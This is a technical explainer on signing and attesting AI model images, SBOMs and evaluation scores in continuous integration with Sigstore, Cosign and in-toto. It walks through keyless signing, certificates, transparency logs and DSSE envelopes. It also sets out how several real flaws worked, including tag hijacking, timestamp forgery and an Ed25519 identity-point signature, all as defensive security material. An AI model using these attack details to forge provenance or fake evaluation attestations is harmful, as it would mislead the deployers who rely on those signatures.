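# Signing and attesting AI model images, bills of materials and evaluation results in continuous integration

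## Digests, signatures and the claims they carry

Artifact signing attaches a cryptographic signature to a piece of software so that recipients can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Linux distributions have signed their packages for decades. Teams that ship machine-learning systems have adopted the practice too. Besides the program, they can sign the model's weights (the billions of numbers that training produces) and the test scores that justified the release. The service that builds the software usually does the signing.

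That service is continuous integration (CI). When a developer pushes a change to the team's code repository, the CI service starts a machine and runs the steps listed in a workflow file kept alongside the code. One run of these steps on one machine is a job. Jobs compile and test the code. Some also publish releases, so they hold the publishing credentials, and anyone who controls one of these jobs can decide what users receive.

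A hypothetical team keeps its code in a repository named example/triage. Its workflow, release.yml, builds a package containing an inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests) and a language model with 8 billion parameters, which the team has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own data. At two bytes per parameter, the weights take up 16 GB. The workflow also writes a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of the package's components, and tests the model on 1,000 questions. The model answers 918 correctly, three more than the team's 91.5% release threshold requires. Someone at another company now has to decide whether to run the model.

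### Digests, images and tags

That person first needs a way to identify the package exactly. A cryptographic hash function turns any string of bytes into a short, fixed-length output called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, returns 256 bits whether the input is a sentence or 16 GB of weights, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. The Open Container Initiative's *OCI Content Descriptors*, the standard for container images, writes a digest as the hash function's name, a colon and the output, so a SHA-256 digest is "sha256:" followed by 64 hexadecimal characters. To check a download, the recipient compares its length with the recorded size, then recomputes the digest and compares it with the recorded one. If the digests match, the bytes are correct even if they came from an untrusted server, provided the recipient obtained the recorded digest securely.

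The package in the example is a container image, which holds a program and everything it needs to run, here including the weights. Most of an image consists of layers, archives of files that stack on top of one another. A small configuration file records how to start the program. A manifest, a short text file, lists the digests and sizes of the other parts. In the specification that OCI Playground reproduces, each manifest refers to exactly one configuration and possibly many layers. The digest of the manifest serves as the digest of the image. A signature over this 71-character digest covers all 16 GB, because changing even one byte of the weights changes the digest of the layer that contains it, which changes the manifest and therefore the digest of the image.

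Any change to an image's contents changes its digest, so a rebuild that differs only in a file's timestamp gets a new digest even though the program behaves identically. An image built for several processor types also has an index, with its own digest, that points to one manifest per type, so two people can hold different digests for what they both consider "the image".

Images are stored in a registry, a server from which other machines download them. Most people request an image by tag, a readable label such as "v1.0" or "latest", rather than by digest, and the registry translates the tag into a digest. The publisher can point a tag at a different image at any time, but "digests are fixed", according to *Images*, a page in the documentation for Kubernetes, the system on which many companies run their containers. If a request contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest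 to fetch the image.

On 22 April 2026 an attacker logged in to Docker Hub, a large public registry, with valid credentials belonging to the security firm Checkmarx and moved five existing tags of the firm's KICS scanner, including "latest", to malicious images. The malicious scanner still worked as before but also sent its output to the attacker, according to Docker's *Trivy, KICS, and the shape of supply chain attacks* (2026). That output often contains passwords, because KICS reads infrastructure configuration files. CI jobs that fetched the scanner by one of those tags while it pointed to a malicious image ran the attacker's version, but jobs whose workflows already specified the old digest did not. Docker spotted the images within about half an hour, partly because their build records named a source repository only one day old.

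Fetching by digest confirms only that the bytes have not changed since someone recorded the digest. As Nesbitt, who writes about package managers, notes in *Signing is for the bad days* (2026), it cannot show "whether they were ever the right bytes". A team that first recorded the KICS digest on the afternoon of 22 April would have pinned the malware.

### Signatures and the keys behind them

A public-key signature supplies part of what the digest lacks. The signer generates two matching keys, keeps the private key *sk* secret and publishes the public key *pk*. Signing a message *m* with the private key produces a short value, σ = Sign(*sk*, *m*). Anyone can then compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, σ), which returns true only if the holder of *sk* signed exactly that message. For an image, the message contains the digest, so a successful check ties the image to a key. Tying the key to a person or an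 organisation usually requires a certificate, in which an authority that both sides trust binds a public key to a name.

Signers have traditionally kept one key pair for years. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, lists the weaknesses of this practice in its *Overview*. Users need a way to confirm that a key belongs to the right person. Signers must keep the private key secret while publishing the public key where everyone can find it and nobody can replace it. After a theft, they must distribute a new key in a way the thief could not imitate. CI makes the private key harder to protect, because a job that signs releases automatically needs access to it. Nesbitt writes that whoever takes over the machine running that job "can sign whatever they like and every client will trust it".

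OpenAI had to replace its signing certificates twice in the spring of 2026. On 31 March a workflow that signs its macOS apps downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios, a widely used programming library. The workflow had access to the certificate that macOS uses to recognise genuine OpenAI software. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), the malware probably did not obtain the certificate, but the company still had to treat it as stolen. It rebuilt its macOS products under a new certificate and gave users until 8 May to update, since revoking the old one at once could have blocked new installations of genuine apps. One cause was again a movable tag, this time on a third-party build step. Then in May, according to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), malware on two employees' devices reached code repositories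 that contained signing certificates for iOS, macOS and Windows, and the company replaced its certificates again. It found no misuse in either case. A long-lived key can therefore cause a month of disruption even without evidence that anyone stole it. Sigstore's remedy is to use a fresh key for each signature, with a certificate that expires within minutes.

Short-lived keys do not help if the signature algorithm itself is broken. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithm, saw no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda infers from a 2 December advisory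 by the US National Security Agency that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people had believed. Cosign, Sigstore's command-line tool, has long used one of these curves, P-256, by default. If Valsorda is right, someone who knew the method could forge a signature without stealing anything. His summary concerns signatures and key exchange, not hash functions, so digests look safe for now. His conclusion about the curves is an inference, but it is reason enough for a team choosing signing tools today to ask when those tools will support post-quantum signatures.

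### Three kinds of claim

A signature over a digest alone carries very little information. To convey more, the signer writes a statement about the digest and signs that statement, producing an attestation. Most tools write attestations in the in-toto format. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, with editors from Google, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters, sorts the possible statements into three kinds.

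| Kind of claim | General form | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | X has this digest, according to A | The released image has this digest, according to release.yml |
| Provenance | Process P made X from inputs I, according to A | release.yml built the image from this commit and this base model, according to release.yml |
| Property | X has property P, according to A | The model answered 918 of 1,000 questions correctly, according to release.yml |

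The SBOM fits the last row, with the list of contents as the property.

Each form ends in the same words, and they are the most important part. A valid signature shows that identity A made the statement and that nobody has altered it, but not that the statement is true. In the table, A is a workflow, which would sign the number 918 whether it came from an honest test or from a line of code that prints "918".

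The signer, A, can be a chip instead of a person or a workflow. Some jobs run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), hardware that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the machine's administrator. The hardware signs a statement of which program it loaded, and the reader relies on the chip's manufacturer.

The Coalition's paper is not quite consistent about what signing guarantees. It acknowledges that signing does not in itself guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, but elsewhere it tells model users that they can "be assured" of a score above some threshold if the attestation contains one. The attestation assures them only that the producer signed the score. The paper's claim about distribution is better supported. If a model hub or mirror tampers with the weights, the signature no longer verifies, so a user who checks it need not trust the hub.

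### A signer who lies once

The Coalition recommends the claimant model because a signed claim can still be false. The user first decides which identities to trust, then checks the signature, then believes the claim. If the claim turns out to be false, the user trusts that identity less.

The paper takes the idea from people who build public logs, whose version is more demanding. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, part of the documentation of an open-source logging system, defines four roles. A claimant makes a claim; a believer acts on it in a way they would not if it were false; a verifier can find out whether it is true; and an arbiter hears about false claims and can act on them. In the model's worked example, website certificates, a certificate authority claims that a domain's owner authorised it to issue a certificate, and the browser believes the claim. Only the domain owner can tell whether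 the claim is true, and the browser's maker can remove a dishonest authority from its list of trusted authorities. Claims must also be falsifiable. If believers act before anyone has checked a claim, verifiers must be able to discover every claim that believers relied on, which is the reason for public logs.

The Coalition's summary keeps the roles of claimant and believer but says little about who checks the claims. Google TrustFabric's *A guide to applying the Claimant Model* shows why checking matters, using an invented phone maker that signs and logs its software updates. Logging alone does not make an update safe, because a thief with the company's key could log a malicious update too. Somebody has to check each part of the claim. The company can check whether a hash belongs to a real release, anyone can check whether a version number appears twice, and a security firm can check whether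 the update contains malware. If nobody acts on what they find, phones will keep installing the bad update even after it is discovered.

Suppose that the triage model really scored 905, and that a developer edits the workflow so that it reports 918. The signature verifies, the score clears the threshold, and the company that relied on it deploys a model that should have failed. The team faces consequences only if somebody finds out. An outsider would need the weights, the grading code and the same 1,000 questions, and many teams keep their test questions private so that they do not leak into training data. Even with all three, a rerun that gives 905 would not prove the score was false, because a model's answers can vary from run to run and the team could blame chance for the difference. Evaluation scores also have no equivalent of the browser maker. *Claimant model*, from the logging project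 Sigsum, acknowledges the same problem in the far simpler case of a signed checksum, where only the publisher can verify the claim, there is no official arbiter, and a false claim harms the publisher's reputation.

A calculating signer would compare the gain from a lie, G, with the probability of exposure, p, times the value of the trust at stake, L, and lie when G > pL. For a score on private questions, p is close to zero, so even a large L hardly matters. L may also be small, for instance if the signer has no track record or can open a new repository under another name next week. Both p and L are much higher for a well-known company that releases every month and whose claims outsiders can test. In either case, the first user deceived gets nothing back. Users can also blame the wrong party. The KICS attacker published under Checkmarx's name, so a user who knew only that name would have trusted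 Checkmarx less.

Trillian's documentation allows for this by letting the believer choose whether to act before a claim is verified. Acting first and leaving the checking to others is reasonable when the stakes are low and the claimant is in good standing. As the possible loss grows, the believer should wait until someone has verified the claim. A cautious deployer of an 8-billion-parameter model can do much of the checking alone, at modest cost, by testing the model with its own questions before release.

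Before it runs the triage image, such a deployer would want answers to these questions:

- Are these the exact bytes that the team published, and which digest identifies them?
- Did release.yml in example/triage sign them, or a different workflow, a copy of the repository or someone with a stolen credential?
- Which commit, base model and training data went into the build, and could anyone have interfered while it ran?
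- What does the image contain, and did the SBOM tool inspect the finished image or only the source files?
- Did the evaluation run on these weights? Who wrote and graded the 1,000 questions, and how many attempts came before the 918?
- Does the inference server load the weights that the team signed?
- Could the model behave in some way that neither its build record nor its score would reveal?
- If one of the answers is false, who is in a position to notice, and how would the deployer hear of it?

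## Keyless signing from a continuous-integration job

Keyless signing lets the triage team show that release.yml in example/triage signed an image, without storing a private key anywhere. Despite the name, Cosign creates a key pair for each signature, then discards the private key moments later. This leaves a short-lived certificate that ties the public key to the workflow, and evidence of the time of signing. Three Sigstore services supply these: Fulcio, the certificate authority; Rekor, the public log of signatures; and a timestamp authority, which certifies times.

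### One signature, step by step

After release.yml pushes the triage image to the registry, the job needs an OIDC token to sign it. This token is a short-lived signed statement from the CI service that identifies the run. On GitHub Actions, the workflow file must contain the permission `id-token: write`. On GitLab, the job must list a token whose audience is "sigstore". Sigstore's *OIDC Usage in Fulcio* requires the audience field, which restricts the token to one recipient, so Fulcio rejects a token intended for a cloud provider. The token also contains the issuer, an issue time, an expiry time and details of the run, such as the repository, commit and workflow file. Because the CI service fills in these details and signs the token, the job cannot pose as another workflow.

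The permission applies to the whole job, so any program running in it can request a token, including a compromised dependency that the build has downloaded. GitLab's *Use Sigstore for keyless signing and verification* recommends building and signing in the same job so that nobody can tamper with the image between the two steps, but this also lets code that runs during the build request a token.

Cosign then generates the key pair. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the private key exists only in memory and never reaches the disk or any Sigstore service. Cosign uses the token only to obtain the certificate, although according to GitLab's page it also requests the key with the token.

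To get that certificate, Cosign sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, as Sigstore's *Certificate Issuing Overview* describes. Fulcio checks that its configuration lists the issuer, that the issuer's signature is valid and that the token has not expired. Sigstore's public service accepts tokens from GitLab.com, for example, but a company running its own GitLab server would need its own Fulcio or a stored key.

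Fulcio copies the identity of the run into a certificate valid for about ten minutes, here from 14:02 to 14:12. It first sends a preliminary version to a certificate transparency log, a public list of every certificate Fulcio issues. The log returns a signed promise to include the certificate, and Fulcio adds this promise to the final version. Verifiers must reject certificates without this promise, so Fulcio cannot secretly issue a certificate that they would accept.

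Once it has the certificate, Cosign signs a short message containing the image's digest. The job should pass Cosign the digest rather than the tag, because someone could move the tag between the build and the signing.

Cosign also needs evidence that the signature existed before 14:12. It sends a hash of the signature to the timestamp authority, which returns a signed RFC 3161 timestamp containing that hash and the current time. Then it sends Rekor the signature, the certificate and the hash of what it signed.

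Rekor arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. It hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, covers the whole log, and it signs that root. To prove that an entry belongs to the tree, Rekor returns the neighbouring hash at each level, which lets a verifier recompute the root. For a log of a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte in total. Altering or deleting an old entry changes the root, and anyone who kept an earlier root can detect this.

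Finally, Cosign packs the certificate, the signature, the timestamp and the log entry with its proof into one file, called the bundle. For an image, it stores the bundle in the registry as a separate item that refers to the image. The private key is held only in memory and is lost when Cosign exits. Someone who downloads the image years later can check the bundle without contacting any Sigstore service.

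### What the certificate contains

A Fulcio certificate for a CI job is much more specific than one for a person, which contains little more than an email address. Sigstore gives each extra field a number under a common prefix (the issuer is field 8, the numeric repository ID is field 15) and lists the part of the token that supplies its value. The table's values come from the triage example and omit GitHub's address, which precedes the repository and workflow in a real certificate.

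| Field | Value for the triage image on GitHub | Source in a GitLab token |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (subject alternative name) | example/triage/.github/workflows/release.yml@refs/tags/v1.0 | `ci_config_ref_uri` |
| Issuer | the address of GitHub's token service | `iss` |
| Build signer digest | commit containing this version of release.yml | `ci_config_sha` |
| Source repository | example/triage | `project_path` |
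| Source repository digest | commit that the job built | `sha` |
| Source repository identifier | 81203344 | `project_id` |
| Owner identifier | 5521907 | `namespace_id` |
| Runner environment | github-hosted | `runner_environment` |
| Build trigger | push | `pipeline_source` |
| Run invocation | run number and attempt | `project_path` and `job_id` |

The identity and the source repository can differ. Many organisations keep one shared signing workflow that all their repositories call. The identity then contains the path of the shared workflow, and only the source repository field shows which repository's code the job built. A verifier who checks only the identity would accept an image from any repository that calls the workflow.

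Names can also be reused. If example renames its account, someone else may be able to register the old name and create a repository called triage with a file called release.yml. The numeric identifiers are permanent, so a new account or repository with an old name has different ones. npm, the JavaScript package registry, ignored these identifiers until this year, which left more than 1,500 packages open to takeover, according to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026).

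Sigstore's public service records certificates in a public log even if the repository is private, so signing a confidential project through it publishes the project's name, workflow filename, commit and the time of each release. Private projects may need a private Sigstore installation for this reason alone.

### Trusted roots and expired certificates

To check the bundle, a verifier needs the public keys of Fulcio, both logs and the timestamp authority. Sigstore collects them in a file called trusted_root.json. Anyone who can replace this file on the verifier's machine can impersonate all of Sigstore to that verifier.

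Sigstore distributes the file through The Update Framework (TUF), a system for delivering updates safely even if an attacker controls the download server. Five people from different companies and universities keep the top-level keys offline. Changing those keys requires three of the five signatures, according to Sigstore's *Threat Model*. Cosign comes with an initial copy of the root and fetches later versions itself. The files expire, so a client notices if someone keeps serving it an old version. TUF also delivers signing_config.json, which tells signers where to find the services. Petrov (2026), who compared ways of distributing these files within a company, points out that service addresses and certificates change over time, so copying them by hand is a poor idea.

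By the time anyone checks the triage image, its certificate will have expired, probably months ago. A browser rejects an expired website certificate because it needs to know who controls the site now. The image's verifier needs to know who controlled the key when it made the signature. If *t* is the time in the bundle, the verifier accepts the certificate when

14:02 ≤ *t* ≤ 14:12

on the day of the release. The date of the check does not enter into it.

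This rule works because the timestamp shows that the signature already existed at *t*, and only someone with the private key could have made it. Fulcio issued the certificate only to a holder of a valid token for release.yml, and the key was discarded soon afterwards. With certificates that last for years, publishers have to re-sign everything before the old one expires. A ten-minute certificate mostly avoids having to do that or replace stolen keys.

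### What has to be true

Each link depends on someone behaving correctly.

Keyless signing relies first on the CI service, because Fulcio treats a valid token from an accepted issuer as complete proof of identity. An attacker who took over GitHub's token service could sign as any workflow in any repository on GitHub, and nothing in the signatures would look wrong. Someone who stole a single token could do the same for one workflow until the token expired. An attacker with permission to push code to the repository doesn't need to take over the service or steal a token. In September 2026 one such attacker released malware with valid provenance through a package's real workflow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*.

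Whoever controls Fulcio can issue certificates for any identity from any issuer, and verifiers will accept them as long as they appear in the certificate log. The holders of the top-level keys can recover by revoking Fulcio's key through TUF and including the time of the compromise, so that older signatures stay valid. Debian's *CVE-2026-49478* describes a smaller weakness, made public in 2026. Fulcio versions up to 1.8.5 followed redirects to other servers when fetching an issuer's public keys, so a malicious or compromised issuer could get Fulcio to store false keys. Version 1.8.6 blocks the redirects.

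The operators of the two logs have less power. A dishonest operator of the certificate log could hide certificates, refuse to accept new ones or show different users different histories. A dishonest operator of Rekor could deny that a genuine signature exists. Neither could sign an image as release.yml without help, because neither has a private key that matches a certificate.

The ten-minute limit, however, works only with a trustworthy clock. The original version of Rekor also supplied the time, so its operator could have backdated an entry. Verification software can also accept a false time even when the log's time is correct. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-48816*, sigstore-js, the JavaScript client, read the time from a field that some bundles did not protect cryptographically. Whoever supplied such a bundle could set the time to any value.

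A false time is useful only to someone who also has the private key for an old certificate, and that key should no longer exist. If malware had copied the key from the job's memory, the thief could sign anything as release.yml until 14:12. From 14:13 on, a new signature would get a timestamp outside the window, and verifiers would reject it. After the certificate expires, an attack therefore works only if the key survives and the time check also fails. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48791*, an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that version 2.0.0 of the Java client accepted signatures from a stolen temporary key used with its old certificate. The shared test that should have caught this error was also faulty. The entry rates the flaw as low severity, 2.0 out of 10, because an attacker would first have to steal a key that exists for only moments.

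### What monitoring adds

Public logs expose misuse only if somebody reads them. Sigstore relies on the people whose identities appear in Fulcio's log to check it for suspicious certificates, because Fulcio does not do so itself. Any outsider can monitor a log on everyone's behalf to confirm that it only grows and that everyone sees the same version. A second kind of monitoring searches for entries under a particular identity, and only the owner of that identity can judge the results.

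Sigstore's rekor-monitor does both and runs as a scheduled GitHub workflow. The triage team could give it the exact identity of release.yml and compare each entry with its own list of releases. An entry at 03:00 on a day without a release would mean that someone had stolen a token, or that Fulcio or the CI service had issued something it should not have. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* reports that these signatures have spread to package registries such as PyPI and Maven Central, which makes such searches relevant to far more teams. Sigstore also publishes a copy of the whole log as a database that anyone can query for research.

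Monitoring the log makes impersonation risky because the victim has a good chance of noticing. It doesn't help detect a false evaluation score, because the log entry for a faked 918 looks the same as the entry for a genuine one, and only the team's own members watch its signing identity.

Monitoring also cannot undo a deployment, because the alert arrives after the image is signed and verifiers may already have accepted it. Sigstore can revoke its own services' keys but has no mechanism for withdrawing one bad signature. The team has to announce the problem, and each verifier has to add the image's digest to a blocklist. A short delay between release and deployment helps if the team reads its alerts within that time.

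### Rekor v2 and Cosign 3

Sigstore redesigned Rekor in 2025, mainly to make it cheaper to run, and launched the first public log of the new kind that October. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* lists several changes that affect signers. One is that Rekor no longer supplies signed times, so Cosign now contacts a separate timestamp authority. Falsifying the time and rewriting the log would therefore require both services to be dishonest. This separation offers less protection if one organisation runs both, as with Sigstore's public instance, but a team can configure a timestamp authority run by someone else.

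The new Rekor processes entries in batches, which adds a few seconds to each signature. It returns the inclusion proof immediately, and signers should keep it with the signature. It accepts only two types of entry, one for files and one for attestations, and the old search index is gone. Each log's address now contains its year, and Sigstore will close a log soon after opening its successor, so a pipeline with a hard-coded address will eventually stop working. Sigstore also plans to add witnesses, independent parties that countersign the root of the tree, which would make it hard for Rekor to show the triage team and the deployer different histories.

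Cosign 3 changes defaults more than features. The single bundle, the trusted root file and the signing configuration were optional in Cosign 2.6. Version 3 uses them by default, although users can still switch them off. Version 4 will remove the old formats and about half of the command-line options. According to the release notes reproduced in GitLab's *chore(deps): update dependency sigstore/cosign to v3*, Cosign has required a signed timestamp for Rekor v2 entries since 3.0.5 and has logged attestations in Rekor v2 only as hashes since 3.1.

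Cosign's developers made the second change so that teams could sign large attestations, because an SBOM for a machine-learning image can run to many megabytes. Logging only a hash also keeps the contents private, but nobody can read a claim in the public log. A reader can see that release.yml signed something at 14:02, but not which image the statement concerns or whether it contains a score of 918. The claimant model depends on outsiders being able to find the claims that others relied on. They can learn from the log that a claim exists and check a copy against the logged hash, but they have to get the copy from the publisher or the registry. If the publisher deletes it, only the hash remains. Rekor v2 does not store attestations, and a team that wants to be accountable for its evaluation results should archive its attestations publicly.

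Logging by hash may help slightly with monitoring. According to Sigstore's documentation, rekor-monitor can search for identities only in the entry type for hashed files. If that restriction still applies, the tool can now search for identities in attestations logged the new way.

Cosign never published 3.0.0 and skipped 3.1.0, both because its release pipeline failed. According to its release notes, 3.1.2 might have been the last of the 3.1 series, but 3.1.3 followed in the summer of 2026. That is the newest widely listed version, and Arch Linux's *cosign 3.1.3-1* (2026), built on 7 September, contains it. Any build from September is too old to include the fixes for a flaw that became known in November.

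### A signature that fits every message

*No, not RSA-2048*, which Dan Lorenc and Alex Tweed of the software security company Chainguard published on 3 December 2026, describes a flaw that bypassed both the time limit on signing and the destruction of the signing key. With one stolen token, an attacker could have signed new files as the victim's workflow indefinitely.

The flaw involves Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme that Sigstore accepts as an alternative to its default. An Ed25519 public key is a point on a curve. One point, the identity point, behaves like zero because multiplying it by any number gives the same point. An honest key generator never produces it, but Sigstore's software accepted it as a public key. When a verifier checks an Ed25519 signature, the message affects only a number that multiplies the public key. If the key is the identity point, the message has no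 effect on the result, so one fixed 64-byte signature passes the check for every message.

Sigstore's time check could not catch this. Suppose a thief used a stolen token at 14:05 to obtain a certificate for such a key, and also obtained a timestamp for the fixed signature. Both would be genuine. A year later, the same 64-byte signature would be valid for a file that did not exist at 14:05, and the old timestamp would still match the signature. A verifier would accept the new file as signed by release.yml within the ten-minute window.

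This attack works even if every service behaves correctly. Fulcio issues the certificate in exchange for a valid token, and the timestamp authority gives the correct time. Destroying the private key doesn't help, because the thief never needs one. A timestamp shows when a signature existed, and the design assumes that the signature belongs to one message. This assumption is so natural that the usual lists of Sigstore's weak points leave it out. It is true for normal keys, since nobody knows a way to find a second message that fits the signature, but it is false when the public key is the identity point.

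Chainguard found the flaw with an automated system that uses AI models to probe running software and passes its findings to human engineers. It reported the problem on 22 November, and Sigstore's maintainers released fixes for the Go, Rust and Python code the same day. The public advisory, GHSA-2j42-fv92-333f, followed on 3 December. Chainguard argues that neither the treatment of the odd key nor the timestamp design was a fault on its own, which is why tools that test one code repository at a time missed the combination.

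A thief would still have needed a token, and tokens last only minutes, but the flaw would have let the thief keep signing files after the token expired. Where a verifier required a Rekor entry as well as a timestamp, the thief should also have had to log every new file, because the entry includes the file's hash. An owner who monitored the identity could have seen those entries. Anyone can also search the certificate log, which contains every certificate Fulcio has issued and its public key, for certificates with unusable keys. Teams should still update their verification software, since a fix in Fulcio alone would not invalidate certificates issued before the fix.

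### When the algorithms age

Even with an uncompromised key, a correct clock and a well-run log, a signature depends on cryptography that may be broken while the software is still in use. An image in a hospital or a factory can run for twenty years. Trail of Bits' *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026) predicts that some of today's signatures will become untrustworthy within ten years.

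Sigstore originally offered almost no choice of algorithm. Most of its components were hard-coded to use P-256 elliptic-curve signatures and SHA-256 hashes. This was deliberate, because allowing a choice has caused serious security holes elsewhere, notably in JSON Web Tokens, the format that OIDC tokens use. Each token has a field naming its signature algorithm, and some programs accepted the value "none", which let an attacker forge any token by marking it as unsigned.

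Trail of Bits, a security company, worked with Sigstore's developers for two years on a safer way to choose signing algorithms. A central registry now lists fixed combinations, such as the P-384 curve with SHA-384, and users cannot assemble their own. The verifier's configuration, not the signed file, determines which combinations are accepted. In a demonstration, the company ran a private Rekor that accepted only P-521 and 4096-bit RSA signatures. Rekor logged a P-521 signature from Cosign and rejected one made with the default P-256. Users can choose the algorithm for signing ordinary files with Cosign's `--signing-algorithm` option. Trail of Bits also wrote Go implementations of two post-quantum signature schemes, ML-DSA and LMS.

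Such schemes became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic issued the joint statement about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Both companies plan to move their own systems to post-quantum algorithms by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, and their critical systems sooner. The statement names no algorithm, so it is unclear whether a longer curve such as P-384 would help or whether all elliptic curves are at risk, and moving from P-256 to P-384 is at best an easy precaution.

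If P-256 fails, Sigstore loses the benefit of throwing keys away. An attacker could compute private keys from public keys, and Fulcio's public log contains the public key for every signature, so the attacker could recover every key destroyed since the service opened. Timestamps would still limit the damage, because a new signature could not get an old time. But this protection holds only if the attacker cannot also forge the signatures of Fulcio and the timestamp authority. An attacker who could forge Fulcio's signature would not need old keys and could write a new certificate for release.yml.

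A post-quantum key in the CI job does little by itself, because the certificate, timestamp, log root and TUF files are also signed, and an attacker will target the weakest signature. Sigstore (2025) planned to let signers experiment with ML-DSA keys before it upgraded its public services, which would leave this gap open for some time. The services are written in Go, and their upgrade would wait until Go included a well-tested ML-DSA implementation, which the project expected in February 2026 at the earliest.

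The project chose ML-DSA over another standard, SLH-DSA, because its signatures are a few kilobytes rather than roughly ten. Today's elliptic-curve signatures are only tens of bytes. The difference hardly matters for the 16 GB triage image, since ten kilobytes is less than a millionth of its size, but it does for a public log that stores a signature and a certificate for every release of every package. SLH-DSA's advantage is that its security relies only on hash functions, while ML-DSA's relies on mathematical structures called lattices. OpenAI and Anthropic say their findings have no connection to Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography. A team with a few very long-lived releases might still prefer SLH-DSA despite its larger signatures.

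Sigstore's plan leaves the transition partly undecided. During the changeover, a release may have both an old and a new signature. An attacker who can forge only the old kind could delete the new one, and the verifier might accept what is left. Verifiers can prevent this by refusing any release without a post-quantum signature, but if they do so too early they will reject most existing software. The plan also put little urgency on the deadline, on the grounds that ordinary internet users had little reason to worry yet. The December disclosures have made that judgement outdated. New products for US national security systems were already required to use post-quantum algorithms from 1 January 2027.

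The hash functions appear sound, so an old log entry remains good evidence that a signature existed on a particular day, provided that someone independent kept a copy of the log's root from that time. Before the services change, a team should therefore store the whole bundle with each release, including the inclusion proof, and keep copies of the roots. It should also list the releases still in use and be able to sign them again. For the triage image, this means keeping the 16 GB of weights and the original evaluation record, because a new signature on an old digest is of little use if nobody can check what the digest refers to.

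## What an in-toto attestation is and how it is attached to an image

The plain signature that release.yml made at 14:02 shows only that the workflow signed the image's digest. An attestation is a signed statement about that digest, for instance that the workflow built the triage image, scanned it or tested it.

in-toto, an open-source project for recording how software is made, divides an attestation into layers. The predicate holds the claim. The Statement lists the digests that the claim concerns and names the kind of claim. The envelope carries the signature. One more layer, the in-toto bundle, groups several attestations in a file. It is unrelated to the Sigstore bundle that Cosign makes for each signature.

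### The Statement

A Statement is a short document in JSON, a plain-text format made of named fields. For the evaluation of the triage image it could look like this:

```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto.io/Statement/v1",
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "registry.example.com/triage",
      "digest": { "sha256": "9f2c41...e07b" }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "example.com/evaluation/v1",
  "predicate": {
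    "correct": 918,
    "questions": 1000,
    "requiredPercent": 91.5
  }
}
```

A real Statement has all 64 digits of the digest, and its two type names are full web addresses. A program uses the predicate type to determine how to read the predicate, which here is in a format the team invented. The address is only a unique name, so no page needs to exist there.

The subject is the thing the claim is about. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* allows several subjects in one Statement and matches them by digest alone. The name is an optional label. A vulnerability scan can omit it because the results apply whatever the file is called. One subject can have digests from several hash functions, and a match on any of them is enough, so the match is only as secure as the weakest function the verifier accepts. Researchers have been able to create pairs of files with the same SHA-1 digest since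 2017. If a Statement listed both SHA-1 and SHA-256 digests, and the verifier accepted both, a dishonest contributor could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one with the same SHA-1 digest, and the attestation for the first would match the second. Verifiers should therefore decide in advance which functions they accept.

A verifier has to compare the digests as well as check the signature, because a valid signature doesn't show that the attestation is about the file being verified. According to Vulners' *sigstore-ruby verifier returns success for DSSE bundles with mismatched in-toto subject digest*, Sigstore's Ruby client detected mismatched digests before version 0.2.3, but its main function ignored the failure and returned success. Someone could have presented a malicious file with a genuine attestation about a different, harmless file, and the client would have accepted it.

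### The envelope

The envelope format is DSSE, short for Dead Simple Signing Envelope. It contains the Statement as its payload, a payload type ("application/vnd.in-toto+json" for Statements) and one or more signatures. The signer does not sign the payload alone. Sigstore's *package dsse* defines the signed string as

PAE(type, payload) = "DSSEv1" + SP + LEN(type) + SP + type + SP + LEN(payload) + SP + payload

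where SP is a space and LEN gives a length in bytes. For a Statement of 420 bytes, the signed string begins "DSSEv1 28 application/vnd.in-toto+json 420", followed by the Statement itself.

Signing the type along with the payload prevents a program from mistaking one kind of document for another. Suppose a company used one key to sign both attestations and deployment orders. If the signature covered only the payload, an attacker could give a signed attestation to the program that reads deployment orders, which might find fields it recognizes and act on them. When the signature also covers the type, changing the type invalidates the signature. The signed string includes lengths that mark where the type ends and the payload begins, so nobody can shift characters from one to the other. The verifier checks the exact bytes it received before parsing them, so two programs can format JSON differently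 without invalidating each other's signatures.

A flaw in Sigstore's JavaScript code, made public in June 2026, weakened this protection in every version up to 3.2.0. OSV's *@sigstore/core has DSSE payloadType type-binding failure* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, reports that the library kept only the last byte of each character's code when it built the signed string. The letter "t" has the code 0074 and "Ŵ" has 0174, so the library turned both into the same byte. An attacker could swap one for the other in the payload type after signing, and the signature would still verify. Because the swapped characters must share their last byte, the attacker could turn a real type into gibberish but not into another ordinary type. The flaw is therefore dangerous mainly to programs that handle unknown types carelessly. OSV rates it medium, 5.4 out of 10, and version 3.2.1 fixes it.

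### Signing and attesting with Cosign

Cosign has one command for each job:

```
cosign sign "$IMAGE"
cosign attest --type example.com/evaluation/v1 --predicate eval.json "$IMAGE"
```

In the second command, the user supplies only a file containing the predicate. Cosign looks up the image's digest, adds the rest of the Statement, and signs the result.

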